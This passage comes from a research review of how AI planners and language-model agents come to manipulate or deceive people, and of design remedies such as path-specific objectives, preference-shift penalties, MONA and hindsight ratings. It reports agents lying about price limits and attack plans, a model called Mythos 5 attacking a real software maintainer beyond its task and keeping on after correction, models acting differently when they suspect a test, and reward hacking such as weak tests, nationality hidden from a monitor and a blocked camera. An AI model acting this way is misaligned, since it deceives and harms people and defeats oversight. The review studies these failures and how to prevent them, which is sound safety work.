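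The experiment can't show whether the agents failed to notice how trusting a customer was, or noticed and didn't use the information. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model could learn from many rated conversations that gullible and independent users reward different replies.

### AI agents bargaining with AI agents

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, gave AI agents explicit information about the other side. An AI buyer and an AI seller bargained over cheap goods such as rice or soap. Each had a limit, the price it could get elsewhere. If the buyer could buy rice elsewhere for $2 and the seller could sell it elsewhere for $1, any price in between would benefit both.

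The researchers varied who knew whose limit. A seller that knew both limits also learned from its instructions that the buyer did not know the seller's. Another language model then rated how honest each agent had been about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helping the other side even at its own expense. A score of 2 meant that the agent kept things to itself but did not mislead. Averaged over five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the scores were:

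| What the agent knew | Seller's honesty | Buyer's honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Only its own limit | 1.20 | 1.66 |

In all four cases, the other side did not know the agent's limit, so the agent could mislead it about that limit. Buyers were less honest when they knew how low the seller could go. Sellers misled buyers about equally whether or not they knew how high the buyer could go. One Claude Opus 4.7 seller said it couldn't go below $2.30 for a loaf of bread when its real limit was $1.32.

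The study can't show whether sellers are more honest with well-informed buyers, because the researchers did not rate honesty when both sides knew both limits. They also did not test the effect of warning a buyer that the seller knew more. An uninformed buyer's instructions only gave a range for the seller's limit.

The informed agents' misleading claims didn't get them a better deal. Game theory predicts that the better-informed side will get most of the gains from a trade, but the uninformed side got about 65% of them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed agents conceded too much in response to the other side's ambitious opening offers.

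Training for profit made the agents better at bargaining and less honest. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to sell to an untrained buyer that did not know its limit. The seller's honesty score fell by 0.44 points with one training method and 0.72 with another. With the second method, the average price was higher than the buyer would have paid elsewhere. Training the buyer instead lowered its honesty score by about 0.35 points. In both cases, the reward depended only on the agent's share of the gains, not on whether it lied.

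The trained sellers' honesty fell even more, by 0.74 and 0.85 points, when neither side knew the other's limit, a condition they had not trained in. So they were not singling out a particular kind of buyer. The honesty scores may also partly reflect prices. In one example, a trained seller's opening message was as bland as the untrained model's, but it asked $7 for salt that the buyer could get elsewhere for $6.17, and the judge gave it 0 for honesty.

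### Permission to lie

Instructions can change an agent's honesty more than information about the other party does. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 AI agents running on GPT-5 mini compete for resources in a simulated world. Each turn, an agent could tell its neighbours whether it would attack next and whom. When the researchers did not mention lying, 44% of these declarations were false. When they told the agents that lying was allowed, the figure rose to 65%.

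Most of the increase came from agents naming one target and attacking another, which rose from 17% to 34% of declarations. Agents promised peace and then attacked in at most about 2% of cases.

Bhandary and colleagues counted any mismatch between a declaration and the next action as a lie, so some of the 44% may have been changes of mind. For example, an agent might drop a planned attack because its target had grown stronger. Permission to lie gives agents no obvious reason to change their minds more often, so the rise to 65% is better evidence of deliberate deception than the 44%.

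In some runs, agents could also see how often each neighbour had kept its word. This hardly changed the overall rate of false declarations, though it made broken promises of peace rarer. Because each agent sent the same declaration to all its neighbours, the game can show whether a record of past honesty changes how much agents lie in general, but not whether they would lie to some neighbours and be honest with others.

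Permission also increased deception in Ying, Dai and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), in which AI agents competed for contracts from an AI client. There was less room for an increase, because even without permission, each of the six models made at least one false claim in 84% or more of its single-proposal bids.

### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's language model Mythos 5 tried to compromise a software project and deceive its maintainer, a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The model described the people it was targeting as simulated characters.

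If that belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. The institute tested this in a replay with no internet access and no real target, and published the results in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Models on long tasks periodically replace their records with a summary of their work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the situation.

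With about four pieces of extra information, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but with all 16 it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This pattern is less strange if the model was mainly trying to complete its task. In the planning formula at the start of this report, a description of the target matters if it changes the predicted response or the reward. Learning that the target is gullible changes the predicted response, but learning that a person it took to be simulated is real may not, so a planner rewarded only for finishing the task has no reason to stop. It stops only if its objective also penalizes harming real people or going outside its instructions.

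Järviniemi and colleagues also think the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer wasn't. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This resembles the motivated reasoning in Williams and colleagues' therapy model, which also justified what it was already doing.

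Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently continued the attack when they said it would cause real harm. The size of this gap between what they said and what they did depended partly on how the researchers worded the question. Of the seven models compared, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

The institute then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The improvement may therefore reflect better values, better detection of tests, or both. If the newer models behave well only when they suspect a test, they are adjusting their conduct to the people they think are watching.

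*User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, found that some models answered differently when they inferred that the user was a well-known AI researcher or worked for certain AI organisations. They sometimes reported less confidence about their own behaviour and were less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The effects varied between models and between researchers. A change in stated confidence is not necessarily dishonest, since the lower confidence could be more accurate, but researchers who question a model about itself may not get the answers other people would.

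### What a model represents about its user

Language models carry information about their users internally. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes could identify a user's demographic group whether the user stated it or the conversation only implied it. The researchers took measurements when users introduced themselves and after one, three and six more rounds of conversation.

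A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence of a link to behaviour. It measures how much cues about a user's identity change the activity at particular layers of a model. In the strongest cases, the size of this change had a correlation of 0.87 with how much the model adapted its answers to the user. Suppressing the response to these cues worked more reliably than controlling it selectively. The paper does not claim that the model first works out who the user is and then decides how to answer.

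People can also inspect and change these representations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dashboard, built by Chen and colleagues in 2024, that shows a chatbot's current estimate of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users can change the estimate and see how the answers change. Participants said they felt more in control, and the display helped them notice biased behaviour.

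These studies look at demographic traits, but a model that targets people needs an estimate of how easily they can be misled. Researchers could look for that estimate in Williams and colleagues' therapy model by training a probe to distinguish gullible from independent users. They could then change the estimate while leaving the conversation the same. If the model began encouraging harmful behavior in independent users and giving gullible ones sensible advice, that would show that the estimate is a cause of the targeting.

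## Which design changes reduce the incentive to manipulate?

A planner has an incentive to manipulate someone only if its objective counts the resulting reward, it plans far enough ahead to reach that reward, and its model of the person predicts that they will respond as intended. Designers can change any of these conditions, or the feedback from which the planner learns its objective. Message channels, courtesy charges, trust bonuses and reward models that account for what raters see all help in particular settings, and researchers have also proposed more general remedies.

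### Ignoring gains that pass through the person

It is hard to write down which tastes or political beliefs a person should have, and easy for a planner to do harm by changing them on purpose. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid the question of which tastes are good. They change the planner's objective so that it can't gain by altering them:

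$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_a)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{path-specific: } \mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward, $a$ is the planner's action, and $Z_a$ is the person's state after that action. The path-specific objective replaces $Z_a$ with $Z_{\bar a}$, the state the person would have been in if the planner had taken a default action $\bar a$. The planner's choice doesn't affect $Z_{\bar a}$, so the planner can't raise its score by changing the person.

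Suppose a video app shows a user ten videos a week for two weeks, either all documentaries or all clips of people arguing. At first, the user clicks on 6 in 10 documentaries and 4 in 10 clips. A week of documentaries leaves these tastes unchanged. A week of clips changes them to 3 documentaries and 9 clips, and a week of random videos would change them to 5 and 6. The app's planner wants clicks:

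| How the planner scores each plan | Documentaries | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: tastes change as the plan changes them | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| Path-specific: tastes stay as they were | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Path-specific: tastes change as under random videos | 6 + 5 = 11 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| Path-specific: tastes change as under clips | 6 + 3 = 9 | 4 + 9 = 13 |

The ordinary planner shows clips because they make the user easier to please. The path-specific planner shows documentaries with either of the first two defaults, but clips with the last. It gains nothing by changing the user's tastes, but with the last default it assumes they will change anyway, and the clips it shows then change them. A company could easily make this mistake by using its existing feed as the default.

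Designers can predict what a person's tastes would be without the planner's influence by simulating a default policy, writing a rule for how tastes normally develop, or assuming that tastes stay fixed. No experiment on real users can measure the score over several steps, because the score combines the videos from one plan with the tastes that a different plan would have produced. Designers need a simulation or further assumptions about cause and effect to estimate it.

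The method removes a planner's reason to change someone without making it avoid the change. In another of the paper's examples, a robot can reach an ice cream by a long route worth 1 point or a short route worth 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary planner pushes the person into a river. A path-specific planner scores the short route as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long route. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short route.

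Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender whose users came to like whatever it showed them. Path-specific training slowed this drift in taste without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it did not stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. The method is therefore safe only if the planner's unintended effects are harmless. If the videos that most interest a user also radicalise them, the planner will still show those videos because they interest the user. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face pressure from many directions, but they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

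A planner may also have another reason to manipulate. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe a system with a path-specific objective that ignores its influence on whether an operator asks it to shut down. The system still manipulates the operator because this raises its reward in another way. The operator then sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they want, and ends up with an average of −1/4, when shutting down would have given 0. The video app has the same weakness. If a click on a clip earned twice as much as a click on a documentary, even the planner that assumes fixed tastes would show clips, because they would score 16 points and documentaries 12.

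### Charging for changed tastes

A penalty on the change itself covers accidental effects too. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, score each item a user chooses by their current tastes and also by tastes that the recommender did not shape:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,x_t \cdot u_t \;+\; \nu_1\, x_t \cdot u_0 \;+\; \nu_2\, x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{rand}}\,\big]$$

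Here $x_t$ is the chosen item, $u_t$ and $u_0$ are the user's current and initial tastes, and $u_t^{\text{rand}}$ is the tastes they would have developed with a random recommender. The product $x \cdot u$ measures how much someone with tastes $u$ would value the item. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the size of the penalty. An item loses points if it appeals only to tastes the recommender created.

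With both weights at 1, the video app adds up the first three rows of the table. Documentaries score 12 + 12 + 11 = 35 and clips score 13 + 8 + 10 = 31, so the app shows documentaries. If both weights were below 0.2, it would show clips. But even with both weights at 1, changing the user still adds to the planner's score.

The random recommender stands in for an unobservable ideal in which the user could see and consider everything available. It is a crude substitute because random videos also change people. If most videos in the catalogue were clips, the "uninfluenced" user would be someone who had watched mostly clips.

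Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users:

| Recommender | Engagement | Engagement plus both safety terms |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | 6.33 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 16.05 |

The penalty lowered the far-sighted recommender's engagement by about 30%, and users' tastes stayed much closer to both baselines. It worked almost as well, with a score of 15.52, when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices. This matters because a real company can't observe tastes directly. The penalised recommender's totals were high partly because it was trained to maximise them. The researchers also designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from changing users' tastes.

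A penalty like this also discourages good changes. A music app would be penalized for helping someone discover jazz, even if they were delighted. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. They claim only that changes close to a trusted baseline are less likely to go badly wrong, not that they know which changes are good. They use more than one baseline because strictly following any single one would be a mistake. For example, a planner that optimized only for people's initial tastes would try to stop those tastes from ever changing.

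### Shortening the planner's horizon

The video app's plan pays off in the second week. A planner that considered only the first week would show documentaries, but it would also miss useful plans that take time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the useful plans by having an overseer do the looking ahead. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest

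$$r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. MONA favours the action with the highest

$$r_t + r_t^{\text{approval}}$$

where the approval term is the overseer's judgement, made before seeing any results, of how much the action will help later. An action that secretly sets up a later reward earns nothing for it unless the overseer can see why the action is a good idea.

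The researchers compared the two methods on three tasks, giving both the same rewards at each step:

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write tests so simple that a bad program passes | To write better programs, despite lower measured rewards |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | To hide the nationality in the summary's tone | To decide without using nationality |
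| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | To block the camera and push in two boxes | To push in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers made nationality predict the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model that ordinary training produced described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances with more doubt. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. This is close to deception as the term is used here, because the description in the first step misleads the monitor about how the model will decide.

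The evidence that the monitor taught the model to hide things is weak. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model hid the information anyway. They think it already tended not to mention nationality. The programming task was also somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

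MONA's drawback is that the planner can't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. One compromise is to train the planner on results a few steps ahead. In the box task, a moderate horizon worked well even when the approval was inaccurate, but a long one brought back the camera trick. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm. They gave that advice before Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real software maintainer.

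More fundamentally, much manipulation takes only one step, and MONA leaves the incentive for it in place. A sycophantic answer, for example, wins approval as soon as the user reads it. MONA even gives the model a reason to make the overseer overestimate how useful an action will be. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, short-sighted recommenders also shifted users' tastes, though less than far-sighted ones did. Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step manipulation is usually easier to spot. They say designers should combine MONA with better oversight and make each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

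### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

*RLHS* addresses manipulation that works in a single step. If a shopper asks whether a television has an 8K screen and the chatbot falsely says it does, the shopper may give the chatbot a high rating before finding out the truth. The rating depends on how the shopper expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can change that expectation by lying. The remedy is to simulate what the shopper would do next and what would happen, show the result to the evaluator, and only then ask for a rating.

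The simulated outcome has to be independent of the chatbot's claims. If the simulator is a language model, designers can leave the conversation out of the prompt used to predict whether the television meets the shopper's needs. The simulator can still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them by lying.

The researchers trained one version of Llama-3-8B on immediate ratings and another on ratings given in hindsight. During training, a larger language model acted as both the shopper and the evaluator. The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of the two versions. Each participant had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option.

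| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (choosing to return the item) | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so a company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The study is good evidence that hindsight helps when people can check the outcome quickly and easily. However, the participants were role-playing and did not spend their own money.

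The simulator doesn't need to be very good. In separate tests with simulated shoppers, a version of Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings scored −0.71. Training it on hindsight ratings instead raised the score to 0.18 when the simulator was a model ten times its size, and to 0.12 when the simulator was Llama-2-7B itself.

Farquhar and colleagues argue in their MONA paper that judging actions in hindsight rewards whatever leads to a good-looking outcome, including plans the evaluator doesn't understand. They tested something similar in the loan task by basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The trained model went back to encoding nationality in the summary's tone, even though MONA still limited its horizon. They prefer to have overseers judge actions in advance and to use other methods to catch single-step tricks.

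This objection isn't very worrying for shopping advice, because one answer about a television leaves little room for a long scheme, but it matters more for agents that work for days. Judging in hindsight also relies on the person's values staying the same. After two weeks of clips, the video app's user would look back with their new tastes and probably approve.

### Planning with several human models

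Designers can also keep the objective the same and make the planner less certain how people will respond. Carey and Everitt give an example of when this helps. An assistant shares a person's goal but doesn't know whether they want task 1, task 2 or for the assistant to shut down, which are all equally likely. If the assistant leaves the person alone, they report their wish accurately. If it manipulates them, their report moves one place forward or backward in the cycle from shutdown to task 1 to task 2 and back to shutdown. The assistant can then work out what they really want only if it knows the direction.

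Suppose doing the task the person wants is worth 1, doing the wrong task is worth −1, and shutting down is worth 0. These payoffs reproduce the averages in the paper. Following an honest report then earns 2/3 on average. Manipulating the person earns more, say 0.77, if the planner corrects for the right distortion, but −2/3 if it corrects for the wrong one.

| Assistant's plan | Report moves forward | Report moves back |
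|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone and follow the report | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Manipulate, assuming it moves forward | 0.77 | −0.67 |
| Manipulate, assuming it moves back | −0.67 | 0.77 |

An assistant that is certain of the direction will manipulate the person, with terrible results if it is wrong. If it instead thinks the two directions are equally likely, it expects only about 0.05 from manipulating, so it leaves the person alone. With these numbers, manipulation is the better plan only if the assistant is more than 93% sure of the direction.

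Uncertainty helps because honesty works equally well under both models, while each manipulative plan works under only one. It would not help if one trick worked under every model the planner considered, such as a false claim that every model predicts the person will believe. A planner that judged each plan by the least favourable human model would leave the person alone, however sure it was of the direction. This differs from planning for a worst-case opponent, which led to bluffing in the betting game, because the planner is guarding against a mistake about how the person responds, not against a hostile person.

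The protection may not last, because the assistant could manipulate the person once about something trivial, see which way the report moved, and then be sure enough to manipulate them when it mattered. Designers would have to deliberately keep the assistant uncertain or forbid such experiments.

Carey and Everitt propose three constraints that don't depend on the planner's confidence. The system must shut down whenever the person asks. It must ensure that the person asks whenever continuing would be worse for them than stopping. And it must always be possible to stop the system without leaving the person worse off than a neutral baseline. They prove that a system meeting these conditions does the person no harm on average. But checking the last two conditions requires knowing what the person values, and a system with that knowledge would need instructions much less. The conditions also permit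 some manipulation. For example, a system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, if the total effect was good for them.

### Hints that leave the choice to the person

A planner can also influence people by giving them useful information and letting them decide. *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2021) tested this with a game in which a person and an agent chase two targets through a maze. They can catch a target only by approaching it from both sides, so they have to choose the same one. Some targets look easy to catch but can escape through a side passage. The agent can work this out, but people often can't.

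The researchers built three planners with the same reward and different human models:

- The supportive planner assumes that the person has already chosen a target and won't change it, so it tries to help with that target.
- The explicit planner tells the person which target is best and assumes that they will go for it.
- The implicit planner assumes that the person will watch where it goes, infer which target it is after, and may switch to that one. It therefore picks a route that makes its own target obvious.

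One hundred people in Japan played five games with each planner, and the researchers excluded three who failed a check. Players caught the best target significantly more often with either implicit or explicit guidance than with the supportive planner, and the two kinds of guidance did not differ significantly. But players felt they had more initiative with the implicit planner and found it easier to work with.

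The explicit planner's display was slightly more complicated, which may have lowered its ratings. The maze was also small, so the agent's route was easy to interpret. The planner relied on the assumption that people would trust the agent, which Nakahashi and Yamada recognise may not hold elsewhere.

People can also feel autonomous without being autonomous. Players did not find the implicit planner's target significantly easier to identify than the other planners' targets, and the researchers suggest that players may not have recognised the guidance as the agent's intention. If so, the guidance was covert and therefore counts as manipulation in the sense used here, even if it was helpful.

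The planner's hints were accurate, since the agent was heading for the target it appeared to be heading for, and players could ignore them. But the hints were accurate because of the shared reward, not the human model. The plate-carrying robot had a similar human model but a different reward from the person's, and it misled them. Nakahashi and Yamada did not tell players that the agent's route was a hint. If players were told, the guidance would no longer be covert, and it should still work because they would have even more reason to follow it.
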